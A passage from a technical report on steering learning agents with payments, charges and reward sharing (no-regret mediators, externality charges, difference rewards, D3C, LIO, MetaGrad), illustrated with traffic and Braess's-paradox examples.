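R_i(T) = max over y_i of Σ_t [U_i(y_i, x_−i^t) − U_i(x^t)],

where U_i is its payoff, including any payments, and x^t is what everyone did in round t. In words, it is how much more the agent would have earned by sticking to the best single strategy. An agent has no regret if R_i(T)/T shrinks to zero, and for many standard learning rules R_i(T) grows no faster than √T.

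A mediator watches the agents and can promise them non-negative payments. Its goal is for play to match a chosen equilibrium in nearly every round while its average payment per round falls to zero.

No fixed total budget can guarantee that learning agents will settle on the new behaviour. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both choose B, 1/2 if both choose A, and nothing if they differ. They are used to A, and the mediator wants B. An agent that moves to B alone gives up 1/2, so the mediator has to promise more than that. The agents could collect the payment whenever the mediator offers enough and go back to A whenever it doesn't. Each paid round costs the mediator more than 1/2, so a budget of 100 covers fewer than 200 of them. After that, both agents can choose A forever without regret, because neither would gain by changing alone.

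Zhang, Farina and colleagues use agents like these in their proof, which behave as unhelpfully as the no-regret condition allows. Ordinary learners might stay at B once both were there, since neither would gain by leaving. But a designer who knows only that the agents have no regret can't assume they will stay.

If the total budget can grow and all original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is enough to promise each agent a small bonus α whenever it plays its part in the target, plus 1 if somebody else does not play theirs. Playing its part then earns the agent at least α more than any other action, whatever the others do. Each round in which it plays something else adds at least α to its regret, so an agent with regret of at most √T can deviate in at most √T/α rounds.

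With two agents and a million rounds, this regret limit is 1,000. Setting α = 0.032 keeps each agent to its part in all but about 3% of rounds, and the mediator pays each agent at most about 0.063 per round on average. Over 100 million rounds, setting α = 0.01 reduces the share of rounds in which an agent departs from its part to 1% and the maximum average payment to 0.02 per round, but the maximum total payment to each agent rises from about 63,000 to 2 million.

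These are nearly the promises that Monderer and Tennenholtz use to implement an equilibrium for free, but here the operator pays the bonus α to make learners choose it. In the toy case, ten cars on the hill road and nine cars on it are both equilibria, so an operator could use these promises to move the fleet from ten to nine at an average cost that shrinks towards zero. The all-bypass target isn't an equilibrium, so it keeps costing about 180 minutes' worth of reward every day, however long the cars have been learning.

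The mediator is also limited by what it can observe, since in a game with many steps it may see only the situations that the agents reach. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give an example with n agents and a joint project that succeeds only if everyone joins. When all the agents are playing safe, the mediator must reward an agent for being willing to join, but it must not pay the same reward once the project succeeds. Few situations meet both requirements, so the promised payment must exceed n/2 to be worth enough on average. Therefore, no fixed cap on the payment per round works for every game.

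If the cap may grow with the number of rounds, T, steering works again, but the guaranteed error shrinks only as T^(−1/8) instead of T^(−1/4). Halving the error then takes 256 times as many rounds, instead of 16 times as many. An operator who can read the agents' complete policies gets the faster T^(−1/4) rate, even with a fixed cap.

### Steering agents whose rewards the designer doesn't know

The mediator in this scheme knows every agent's payoffs. A designer who doesn't know them may fail to learn them by raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. A learning agent also reacts to earlier payments, so the point at which it switches may reflect those payments more than its current preferences.

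One method learns how much an agent values its actions by treating the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the designer chooses payments to minimise the agent's total reward. Suppose action A is worth 0.3 more to the agent than action B. If the designer pays less than 0.3 extra for B, the agent moves towards A, and if the designer pays more, the agent moves towards B. By repeatedly lowering the payment for whichever action the agent is taking, the designer ends up paying 0.3 extra for B on average, which reveals the difference. With several agents, the designer also sends each one signals so that it can study them one at a time.

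Once the designer has learned the payoffs, it can steer the agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also allow payments that never stop, as the all-bypass target would need, and subtract them from the designer's benefit. They work out the best long-run result any designer could get from no-regret agents, even one who knew the game from the start. Their algorithm falls short of this result by at most an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4).

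*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with many steps, where the designer sees only what actually happened. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance from the designer's best equilibrium shrinks as T^(−1/4) and the average payment as T^(−1/8). The paper also lowers the bound on the number of rounds needed to learn a one-shot game. With ten cars, two roads and a precision of 0.1, the bound falls from about 10^19 to about 10^8, leaving out constants and logarithms.

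Even 10^8 rounds would take more than 270,000 years at one per day, so a designer could use this method only in simulation or on systems that act very quickly. But the bounds cover any game, and a designer who already knows that the cars affect each other only through congestion has far less to learn.

Both methods also need agents that have no regret within each signal. An agent that runs a separate copy of its learning rule for each signal meets this condition, but a car whose software has no input for signals does not. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) uses signals for a different purpose. Its mediator knows a fact about the world that the players don't, and combines payments with public announcements about that fact.

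### Incentives that adapt while the agents learn

Instead of first working out the right payments, a designer can start with rough ones and correct them as the agents learn. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, charge agent i an amount p_i for each unit of its action x_i, where a negative p_i is a subsidy. Let Φ be the cost that the designer wants to minimise. After each round, the designer moves p_i a fraction β of the way towards

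e_i(x) = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i,

which they call the agent's externality. It is the difference between what a small increase in x_i costs by the designer's measure and what it costs the agent. When the charge equals the externality, the slope of the agent's loss plus its charge is the same as the slope of Φ. An agent that lowers its own costs then also lowers Φ.

They prove that the charges and the agents' behaviour converge to the minimum of Φ under these conditions:

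- For any fixed charges, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and a small change in the charges moves it only slightly.
- Φ is smooth and strictly convex.
- For any fixed charges, the agents' learning converges to the equilibrium.
- Both the agents' steps and the designer's steps shrink over time, but the designer's shrink faster.
- If the agents were always at equilibrium, the designer's updates would converge, and neither the charges nor the actions grow without limit.

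The dilemma in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1 shows why the designer has to change the charges slowly. To minimise the total loss, player 1's charge should equal its externality, 2(x_1 − 1), and player 1 responds to a charge of p_1 by picking −p_1/2. With no charge, it picks 0, which makes the externality −2. If the designer immediately sets the charge to −2, the player jumps to 1, where the externality is 0. The designer then removes the charge, the player goes back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. If the designer instead moves the charge a tenth of the way towards the current externality at each update, the charge steadily approaches −1 and the player's choice approaches 1/2, reaching 0.45 after ten updates.

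Φ can measure something other than welfare, such as the squared distance from (0.2, 0.7), the target that budget-balanced sharing could not reach. The externalities are then −0.4 and −1.4 whatever actions the players take, and subsidies at those rates lead the players to exactly 0.2 and 0.7. These subsidies cost 1.06 per round, twice the minimum of 0.53 from the price formula, because the designer pays for every unit of the action instead of paying only when the player reaches the target.

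Some goals don't meet the conditions. In the toy case, every car on the hill road adds the same 2 kg of carbon dioxide, so emissions rise linearly with the number of cars and are not strictly convex. The method might still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The designer doesn't need to know the agents' learning rule or their complete loss functions, only the slope of each loss at the current behaviour. On a road network, the designer needs only the traffic on each road and how travel time there rises with traffic. In some energy systems, the designer needs even less, because the households' private costs cancel out of the externality. This happens if each household's private cost depends only on its own consumption and the new goal Φ is the sum of these costs plus a public cost. The private costs don't cancel if the new goal ignores them. A designer who adds a concern to the old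 goal may therefore need less information than one who replaces the goal.

Other adaptive methods estimate how Φ would change if the charges changed slightly, and adjust the charges to reduce Φ. Maheshwari and colleagues show with a two-road example that these methods can stop at the wrong charges. On the toy roads, a toll worth 30 minutes would keep every car off the hill road. A slightly different toll would still keep them all off, so Φ would stay the same and such a method would leave the toll unchanged, even if the goal were to minimise total travel time. The externality rule would lower the toll, because a car on an empty road delays no one.

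The condition that learning converges under fixed charges excludes the circling players. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) had already pointed out in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* that their adaptive incentives cannot converge if the agents wouldn't settle even under fixed ones. The money-burning rule does bring the circling players to the target, but it changes the weights as fast as the players move and never stops, while adaptive charges change slowly and are meant to settle.

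Recent methods require the designer to know less about the agents. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the designer does not know how the agents learn and updates the incentives more slowly than the agents adapt. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) estimates the slopes of the agents' costs from their equilibrium responses. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) estimates the agents' preferences from noisy responses in systems that change over time, and the designer deliberately varies the incentives to learn more about those preferences. All three methods rely on the agents being at an equilibrium or heading towards one, so a designer still has to check this first.

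### Rewards that an agent can learn from

Even when learning converges, it may take far too long. Wolpert and colleagues look for rewards with two properties. The first is alignment, which means that a change in an agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward exactly when it advances the global goal. The second, often called learnability, means that the agent can detect its own effect on its reward.

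Rewarding every agent for the global goal gives perfect alignment but poor learnability. Suppose every car in the toy case is rewarded for low total emissions. A car that moves to the bypass cuts the total by 2 kg. If the other nine cars are still choosing roads at random, their choices make the total vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 kg. With 999 other cars, the standard deviation is about 32 kg, and a car needs about 111 times as many days to detect the same 2 kg cut.

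Wolpert and colleagues solve this by rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution, which is the value of the global goal minus the value it would have had without that agent. They call this "wonderful life utility", and other researchers call it a difference reward. Suppose five cars are on each road, so total emissions are 20 kg. Without one of the hill-road cars, the total would be 17 kg, so that car is charged for 3 kg. If it moved to the bypass, the total would be 18 kg, and it would be charged for 1 kg. The difference between its two charges is 2 kg whatever the other cars do, so their choices no longer add noise to the comparison.

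For travel time, the difference reward penalises a car by its own travel time plus the classic road toll. The operator can therefore create this reward by adding the toll to what the car already minimises, without replacing the car's reward.

Wolpert and colleagues tested difference rewards on a version of a problem in which people decide when to go to a bar. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights. A night with y people is worth y·e^(−y/6), which is highest at six people, and the goal is to maximise the total over all seven nights. Since every agent must choose a night, the best arrangement puts six people on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The seventh night is then worth almost nothing, but the total is about 13.2, compared with about 3.1 if the agents spread out evenly.

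Dividing each night's value equally among those present is not aligned with this goal, because an agent always gains by leaving the crowded night for a quieter one. In the experiment, the system performed poorly under this reward and got worse as the agents learned. Giving everyone the global reward led to the optimum, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with difference rewards. When only one night counted towards the goal, the global reward took 1,250 weeks, more than four times as long as with difference rewards. An agent can also calculate its difference reward knowing only the attendance on its own night.

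Difference rewards can fail if agents copy each other. In a second experiment, each "leader" had two followers who always chose the same night as the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of three is worth 10 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, but the followers alone would be worth 9 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. The leader's difference reward is then 1 on Monday (10 − 9) and 5 on Tuesday (5 − 0), so it chooses Tuesday, and the group is worth 5 instead of 10. Treating the three agents as one unit fixes this, because the choice is then between 10 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday.

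Wolpert and colleagues used software to detect agents whose choices were correlated and group them together. In the worst case they constructed, performance was poor and falling until the software regrouped the agents at week 500. Performance then quickly reached the optimum. An operator whose cars follow each other in convoys would need to group them in a similar way.

With reward sharing, the cars may learn slowly even though the five-five split is an equilibrium, because the split requires near-equal sharing, which is almost the same as giving every car the global reward. The toll leads to the same split, and a car can see its effect much more easily.

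### Starting from the old behaviour

When a designer re-purposes a running system, the agents start from what they learned under the old goal. If the new rewards create several equilibria, that starting point can determine which one the agents reach. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show this in a simulated game with one good and one bad equilibrium. The learners reached the good equilibrium from only one of four starting points, which was close to it, and reached the bad one from the other three. With payments that shrink to zero on average, the learners reached the good equilibrium.

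The game with A and B shows how hard it can be for agents to leave the old behaviour. An agent prefers B only if the other agent chooses B more than a third of the time. Raising the reward for choosing B together from 1 to 10 lowers this threshold to about 5%, but agents that try B only 1% of the time will still stay with A. A reward of just over 1/2 for choosing B alone would make them switch, and with ordinary learners the designer could stop offering it once both had switched.

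*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves a more encouraging result. It considers agents that keep their strategy when it is already a best response to the others' strategies, and otherwise may switch to any strategy. In any one-shot game with finitely many players and actions, some sequence of such changes leads from any starting strategies to an equilibrium. Surprisingly, the proof constructs this sequence by first increasing the number of agents that are not best responding, because those agents are free to switch.

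This result shows that a path exists, but a particular learning rule may not follow it, and the path may end at a different equilibrium from the one the designer wants. If the old behaviour is still an equilibrium under the new rewards, every agent is already satisfied and the path ends where it began. Before a switch, the designer should therefore check that the new incentives give at least one agent a reason to leave the old behaviour.

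Agents can also be slow to change when the target is the only equilibrium. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret rule, favours the action with the best total payoff so far. Suppose a car has learned over 1,000 days that the hill road saves it 10 minutes a day compared with the bypass, and the operator then introduces a toll worth 15 minutes on the hill road while the other cars stay where they are. The bypass is now better by 5 minutes a day, but the hill road has a lead of 10,000 minutes, so the car will mostly stay on it for another 2,000 days. The car has no regret during this time, because the hill road is still the best single choice over its whole history. An operator who tested the toll for a month would wrongly conclude that the car doesn't respond to tolls.

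A higher toll shortens the delay, and so does clearing the running totals when the goal changes. In the signalling schemes, a new signal has the same effect as clearing the totals, because Yorulmaz and Başar assume that each agent starts a new learning record when it first sees a signal. But starting over also discards experience that might still be useful, and preserving that experience was one of the reasons for keeping the old agents.

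It is less clear how well neural networks relearn once they have been trained. They can become slower to learn new tasks after long training on old ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. The agents in the bar experiments adapted well when their rewards changed partway through. In one set of runs, performance dipped briefly after the change at week 2,000 and then reached the optimum. But those agents were much simpler than neural networks, as each stored only seven numbers. Willis and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They trained apple-harvesting agents to be selfish before making them share, and the agents adapted, though slowly.

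An operator can test its agents in simulation by training copies of them, alongside newly initialised agents, under the new rewards for the same number of steps. If the new agents reach the target sooner, the operator can keep the old incentives and software but should restart the learning. The operator should also repeat the test with agents trained for different lengths of time under the old goal, because agents that adapt easily after a month of training may not do so after several years.

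## Searching for the incentives by algorithm

Even when agents respond to rewards and settle into stable behavior, the designer has to find the right rewards. In the two-player dilemma, the weights came from two short equations. A system of seven agents with budget-balanced sharing has 42 free weights, and testing every combination of ten values per weight would take 10^42 trials.

Each trial is expensive too, because scoring it means computing an equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

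Practical methods therefore replace the equilibrium with something easier to observe. D3C uses how the agents' losses change as they learn. For each set of incentives, black-box search trains simulated agents until their behavior stabilizes. Meta-gradient methods use the predicted effect of the incentives after one learning step.

### How D3C works

In D3C, the agents search for the sharing weights themselves while they learn to act. Each agent controls one row of the sharing matrix, so it decides how much of its own loss to pass to each of the others. In the version that Gemp and colleagues use for reinforcement learning, each agent does the following:

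1. It starts with a weight of 0.99 on its own loss and divides the other 0.01 equally among the other agents. It can't start at exactly 1, because the update multiplies the weights and would leave a weight of 0 at 0.
2. It shifts its weights slightly in a random direction and keeps this trial mixture for a random number of training steps (5 to 10 in the larger experiments). All the agents continue to train on their mixed rewards.
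3. It compares its average return during the trial with its average return during the previous one.
4. If its return fell, it moves its weights in the opposite direction to the shift, and it moves them further after a larger fall. If its return did not fall, it leaves the weights alone.
5. It starts a new trial.

The agents only need to tell each other their rewards, so nobody has to reveal a policy.

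A penalty can pull the weights back towards the original incentives. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. For an agent that originally kept all of its loss and now keeps a share A_ii, the penalty is −ν ln A_ii, where ν sets the penalty's strength. This is zero if the agent keeps all of its loss, 0.69ν if it keeps half and 2.3ν if it keeps a tenth.

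The rule for changing the weights comes from a bound on a *local* price of anarchy. This ratio considers only the short line between the agents' current behaviour and their next learning step, and compares the worst equilibrium on that line with the lowest total loss on it. Suppose that all losses are positive, their slopes change gradually and the learning step Δt is small. Then, leaving out a term that a constant in the method can make negligible, the local price of anarchy is at most about

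1 + Δt · max over i of max(0, (dℓ_i^A/dt) / ℓ_i^A),

where ℓ_i^A is agent i's mixed loss and dℓ_i^A/dt is how fast it changes as everyone learns. The bound exceeds 1 only if somebody's loss is rising, and the fastest proportional rise determines by how much.

For example, suppose both players in the dilemma start at 0.8 and move down towards 0. Each player's loss falls from 0.68 to 0.5 as both reach 1/2, so the weights don't change. After that, the losses rise. When both players are at 0.25, each loses 0.625, and with a learning step of 0.01 the bound is about 1.008. The players then start to change their weights, although the price of anarchy for the whole game is 2.

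A proportional rise in loss depends on where zero is on the loss scale. Adding 10 to each player's loss lowers the price of anarchy in the dilemma from 2 to 22/21 without changing anyone's choices. Gemp and colleagues therefore use the absolute rise in loss when losses can be negative, although their theorem does not cover this version.

When D3C used exact slopes instead of random trials, it brought the price of anarchy down to 1 in both two-player and ten-player dilemmas, over 1,000 runs of each. A variant in which each agent tried to limit the rise in its original loss, instead of its mixed loss, worked for two players but not for three, five or ten. Another variant, in which agents took on other agents' losses instead of handing out their own, made little progress.

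D3C can also work when some agents refuse to take part. In the ten-player dilemma, each player chooses separately how much to cooperate with each of the others. If everyone is selfish, each player loses 9. If four players stay selfish and the other six use D3C, the six cooperate only with each other and lose about 8.2 each, while the selfish four lose about 9.8 each. This result depends on players being able to exclude others. In the toy traffic case, by contrast, a selfish car benefits whenever another car leaves the hill road.

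Because the search is local, it can also miss a better outcome. Gemp and colleagues give a two-player game with two stable outcomes, where the total loss is −1 in the better one and −0.75 in the worse one. Even with equal sharing from the beginning, agents that start at random end up in the worse outcome about four times in ten. No change in their weights would help, because equal sharing already gives both players the group's objective.

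### Replacing welfare with another goal

Gemp and colleagues designed D3C to maximise welfare. Kwon and colleagues replaced welfare with another global goal, such as the squared distance from a target. This change is easy to program, but several of D3C's original guarantees no longer hold.

The bound is the first part of the method to fail when the goal changes, because its proof divides the total loss among the agents so that each can monitor its own part. A goal such as low emissions does not divide this way, and a car's loss may fall while the fleet's emissions rise. The agents therefore have to judge trial mixtures by g′, which somebody has to measure and report to them. Gemp and colleagues prove a similar bound for the goal of reducing the largest loss, but an agent cannot calculate it from its own loss alone.

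Agents also have less protection when the goal is something other than welfare. When welfare is the goal, an agent whose loss keeps falling has no reason to change its weights. With a different goal, it may have to change them even while its loss is falling, and it may end up worse off, as player 2 does at the reachable target (0, 0.4).

The best outcome may also no longer be a resting point under g′. If the agents reach the welfare optimum under equal sharing, their losses and weights stop changing. The best behaviour under g′ can be a resting point only if it is an equilibrium for some permitted matrix, so the designer has to check again whether the agents can reach it.

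Budget balance still holds whatever the goal is. The condition for a unique equilibrium does too, but it applies to fixed weights and doesn't guarantee that a search will find the right ones.

### Runs on the dilemma

Kwon and colleagues tested D3C on a grid of targets in the two-player dilemma, with three runs for each target. It met the targets in the two reachable quarters of the grid. It came close in the other two, but the error grew with the target's distance from the reachable region.

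Some of that error was unavoidable. With budget-balanced sharing, no search can get closer to an unreachable target than the nearer of the two lines that divide the square. The minimum squared distance is 0.04 for (0.2, 0.7) and 0.25 for the corner (0, 1). Even a perfect search would show the same pattern, so the designer has to compare each result with these minimum errors to judge how well D3C searched.

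The researchers then varied the strength of the KL penalty for four targets: (0, 0), (0.3, 0.3), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5). Without the penalty, D3C found Pareto-optimal solutions, meaning that no other behaviour would have improved either the global goal or the players' average loss without making the other worse. For every target except (0, 0), a stronger penalty made both worse, rather than sacrificing some of the global goal to protect the players.

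This happens because the original incentives lead to (0, 0), where the players do badly. If the target is (0.3, 0.3) and the penalty moves the players back to (0.1, 0.1), the squared distance from the target rises from 0 to 0.08 and the average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.82. A penalty on changes to the incentives protects the agents only if the old incentives led to low losses for them. A designer who wants to protect the agents should put their losses into g′ directly.

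### Cooperation that comes and goes

In the Coins game, two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid where coins of two types appear, one type for each agent. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's type, the other agent loses 2 points. Both do best if each collects only its own type, yet each has an incentive to take every coin.

Gemp and colleagues trained D3C agents on this game ten times, and their total return approached that of agents trained to maximise it directly. In one run, however, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while and then learned to cooperate again. Similar swings occurred under various settings of the algorithm.

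The rewards help explain why the change can be sudden. If we ignore what happens to a coin that an agent leaves behind, an agent gains by taking the other's coin when its own reward has more than twice the weight of the other's. If both agents keep the same share of their own reward, they should cooperate when that share is below two thirds and defect when it is above, so a small drift across this threshold can reverse their behaviour.

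The settings the researchers list for Coins also encourage drift. They include a large constant in the update rule, which makes an agent move away from almost every trial mixture, even if its return has risen. These moves cancel out on average but keep the weights wandering. But random wandering alone would not make both agents turn selfish at the same time, and their weights moved together more than chance would explain (p = 0.018). Perhaps one agent's defection lowered the other's return and so disturbed both sets of weights.

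An operator of a real system may be unable to tolerate such swings. The operator could stop the search once the agents cooperate, fix the weights well below the threshold, and keep training the agents to see whether cooperation lasts.

### Incentives from a separate designer

An operator could train a separate designer to set the agents' incentives instead of having the agents adjust their own. The designer could be another reinforcement learner, which chooses payments and gets a reward when the system does well. The Escape Room game shows why such a designer often fails.

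In one version, five agents can each earn 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if two others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The designer can give agents extra reward for what they do, and slightly more than 1 makes pulling the lever worthwhile. But the agents respond only after many rounds of learning, so the designer's own reward in one round is almost no guide to the effect of the incentives it has just given. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a designer eight times. It succeeded only once, in the run with the random seed they had used to tune its settings.

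#### Waiting until simulated agents settle

One solution is to wait for the agents to finish learning before scoring the incentives. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) do this in simulation in *Coordinating the Crowd*. The designer chooses the parameters of a payment rule, trains agents under it until their behaviour settles, and measures how well they meet the goal. Bayesian optimisation then fits a probabilistic model to the scores so far and picks the parameters with the highest expected improvement. The agents start learning again for each new set.

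The search requires a simulator and either the agents' rewards or a good approximation of them, but not access to the real agents' software. The goal can be anything the designer can measure in the simulator, so switching from welfare to another goal does not require a new theorem.

In one test, 2,000 agents chose where to position themselves, as freelance taxi drivers might. They preferred certain places but disliked crowds. By the end of the search, the agents' spread across the map almost exactly matched the one the designer wanted. In another test, which used a network of 13 roads based on part of London, the designer found three roads to toll within 150 rounds of the search. The training curve for this network covers 6,000 learning iterations, so 150 rounds of that length would take 900,000 iterations.

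The repeated training is one weakness, and it gets worse when the payment rule has many parameters to tune. Mguni and colleagues kept the number small by describing the tolls with a short power series. Their convergence theory also covers only potential games, in which an agent that changes its policy changes one shared function by exactly as much as its own long-run reward. Many congestion models are potential games, but the game with two circling players is not, and its simulated agents might never settle enough to give a meaningful score.

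#### Agents that learn to pay each other

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* avoids the wait by calculating how a reward changes the recipient's next learning step. In this method, LIO, each agent has an ordinary policy and a second neural network that decides how much to reward the other agents for their actions. The agents play a round, learn from the rewards they received and play again. Each agent then works out how the rewards it gave affected the others' learning, and how that learning affected its own reward in the second round. It adjusts the rewards it gives accordingly, with a penalty for giving too much.

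The paper proves that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each therefore has a reason to offer the other a reward of slightly more than 1 for cooperating. The proof assumes that the agents can calculate their learning steps exactly, which they usually cannot in larger games.

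In its basic form, LIO needs the other agents' policy parameters and learning steps. An agent can instead build a model of the others by watching them, but it still has to see or estimate their observations, actions and rewards. Gemp and colleagues also object that the method does not specify where the extra reward comes from. The penalty discourages large incentives, but the method does not deduct them from the giver's reward.

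They also question one of the tests, in which LIO agents learned to divide the work in a small version of Clean Up where ordinary selfish learners had done poorly. Gemp and colleagues ran selfish agents with a different learning algorithm on the same version, and those agents reached the highest possible welfare without any incentives. The test is therefore weak evidence that LIO is needed.

The main limitation of LIO for re-purposing a system is that each agent rewards others for whatever raises its own reward. If nobody's reward depends on emissions, no agent has a reason to reward another for reducing them.

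#### Looking one learning step ahead

In MetaGrad, Yang and colleagues give the same calculation to a central designer, which can pursue its own goal. The agents play and learn under the current incentives, then play again. The designer measures how well the second round meets its goal, then traces that result back through each agent's learning step to calculate how a small change in the incentives would have affected the result.

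The dilemma makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose the designer pays player 1 a subsidy of p for each unit of x_1 and wants x_1 to reach 0.7. After one learning step of size β, player 1 moves to

x_1′ = x_1 − β(2x_1 − p).

A small increase in p raises x_1′ by β times that amount. The designer's loss, (x_1′ − 0.7)², therefore changes at the rate 2β(x_1′ − 0.7) as p increases. This rate is negative while player 1 is below 0.7, so the designer raises the subsidy. The process settles at x_1 = 0.7 and p = 1.4, the same subsidy that the externality rule gives.

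The designer has to know β and the slope of the player's loss to do this. With neural networks, the designer needs the agents' policy parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead train models to imitate the agents, but they did not test this.

In the Escape Room, MetaGrad learned to pay the lever-pullers slightly more than 1 each and the other agents nothing. After subtracting these payments, its score was about 26 with five agents and two lever-pullers, and about 40 with ten agents and five lever-pullers. Both are the best possible scores.

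A harder problem was a simulated economy in which agents collected materials, traded them and built houses, while the designer set income tax rates for seven brackets. The designer's goal was to maximize total income multiplied by a measure of equality. In one version, the agents learned without taxes before the designer introduced any, which makes the test unusually close to repurposing a running system.

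The short look ahead caused trouble. In one closely examined run, the designer first taxed skilled agents heavily, which made incomes almost equal after redistribution and raised the score to a peak at about episode 1,300. The agents then learned that high earnings no longer benefited them, and production fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. The designer later changed the taxes, and production had recovered by episode 100,000. An operator who stopped at the early peak would have chosen the tax policy that led to the fall in production.

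MetaGrad did better than a reinforcement-learning designer in this version. In three of four runs, it ended with a higher score than a fixed schedule based on US federal tax rates. In the fourth, its score dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes. Four runs are too few to estimate how often such drops happen.

| Method | How it judges incentives | What it needs from the agents | Main weakness |
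|---|---|---|---|
| D3C, from Gemp and colleagues | Changes in loss during short trials | Their rewards, plus a measure of any new goal | Local search, unstable weights |
| Black-box search, from Mguni and colleagues | Behaviour after full training in simulation | Their rewards, or a good approximation | Repeated training, theory limited to potential games |
| LIO, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* | The giver's own reward after one learning step | Policies and learning steps, or models of them | No central goal, unfunded rewards |
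| MetaGrad, from Yang and colleagues | The designer's goal after one learning step | Policies and learning steps | Can favour short-lived gains |

An operator with a good simulator should probably begin with black-box search, because it scores incentives after the agents have adapted to them. MetaGrad is more attractive when full training takes too much computation and the operator can read the agents' software.

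All these methods date from 2019 to 2022. Later methods, such as the one in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), need less access. Its slow updates should also make it less likely to treat a brief gain as a lasting one.

Language models could help with the search in other ways. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people could describe the global goal in ordinary language and a reward model trained on human or AI feedback could turn their preferences into a score. A language model could also replace Bayesian optimisation as the source of proposed incentives. It might start with sensible guesses, such as a toll on the busiest road, and write new payment rules instead of adjusting the parameters of an old one. But the designer would still have to test each proposal on agents that had time to adapt. Otherwise the language model could favour a tax policy like the one that looked best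 at episode 1,300.

### Telling a failed search from an unreachable goal

When a search misses its target, the designer needs to know whether to search harder or to allow stronger changes to the incentives. If the system is small enough, the designer should run the linear test for a fixed target first, because no search over the sharing weights can reach a target that fails this test.

If the test produces a matrix, the designer can fix the weights at its values and train the agents without any search. If the agents reach the target, the search caused the original failure. If they don't, the designer should check whether learning is going in circles or has stalled, and whether the matrix creates other equilibria.

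Larger systems may have too many policy parameters for the linear test to be useful. The designer can instead test the search on a target known to be reachable. To create one, the designer picks a permitted matrix at random, trains the agents with those weights fixed and records the behaviour they settle on. The designer then runs the search from the original incentives and checks whether it reproduces that behaviour. A search that fails this test can't be trusted when it misses the real target. If it succeeds on several such targets, including some far from the old behaviour, a miss on the real target is better evidence that the goal is unreachable.

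The designer should set the KL penalty to zero for these tests, since the penalty can keep the search away from a reachable target. The designer should also use more than three runs. In the game where about four in ten random starts lead to the worse outcome, all three runs would find the better one about a fifth of the time, and the designer would then miss the problem.

If the runs end with different errors, the search is probably getting stuck. If they all end with the same error and with some weights close to zero, the budget rule may be limiting them, and the designer can then allow money burning and run the search again. In the dilemma with target (0.2, 0.7), the smallest squared distance possible under budget balance is 0.04. A search that stops at 0.10 can therefore still improve under that rule, but one that stops at 0.04 can get closer only with a wider set of permitted incentives.

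## Trying new goals in a simulated road network and a shared orchard

The two-player dilemma is small enough for a designer to check a search's result against the exact answer. Kwon and colleagues also tried D3C, in which agents adjust their own sharing weights while they learn, on two larger problems: a road network with four drivers, where a few sums still give the exact answers, and a simulated orchard with seven learning agents, where nobody can work out the answer in advance.

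### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Four drivers travel from S to E, either through A or through B. The roads from S to A and from B to E each take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on that road. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. With two drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would take 75 minutes, so this is an equilibrium.

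Now suppose the city opens a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. A driver can use both congested roads and avoid the 45-minute ones. Even with all four cars on it, a congested road takes only 40 minutes, so the shortcut is faster for each driver whatever the others do. All four take it, and every trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an outer route would take 85 minutes.

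This is Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968, in which a new road can make everyone's trip longer. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. When Gemp and colleagues simulated this network, drivers who tried to reduce only their own losses settled at 80 minutes, while D3C drivers averaged close to 65. D3C also shortened the average trip in 1,000 other networks that the researchers generated with the same paradox. An operator could restore the 65-minute trip by closing the shortcut, but re-purposing leaves the roads unchanged.

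### What each goal asks of the drivers

Kwon and colleagues gave the drivers four goals to minimise:

- total commute time
- inequality, which adds up how far each driver's time is from the average
- the sum of total commute time and inequality
- carbon dioxide emissions.

The emissions are hypothetical. Each outer route has one tree and the shortcut has two, and each tree offsets the emissions of one car on its route. A route's emissions are its number of cars minus its number of trees, with a minimum of zero.

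The table compares five ways for the drivers to divide up. Its figures follow from the travel times and the definitions of the goals, but Kwon and colleagues do not give them.

| Drivers on the outer routes | Drivers on the shortcut | Trip times, outer routes | Trip time, shortcut | Mean trip | Inequality | Total time + inequality | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 | – | 80 | 80 | 0 | 320 | 2 |
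| 1 and 0 | 3 | 85 | 70 | 73.75 | 22.5 | 317.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 75 and 75 | 60 | 67.5 | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 75 and 65 | 50 | 66.25 | 35 | 300 | 1 |
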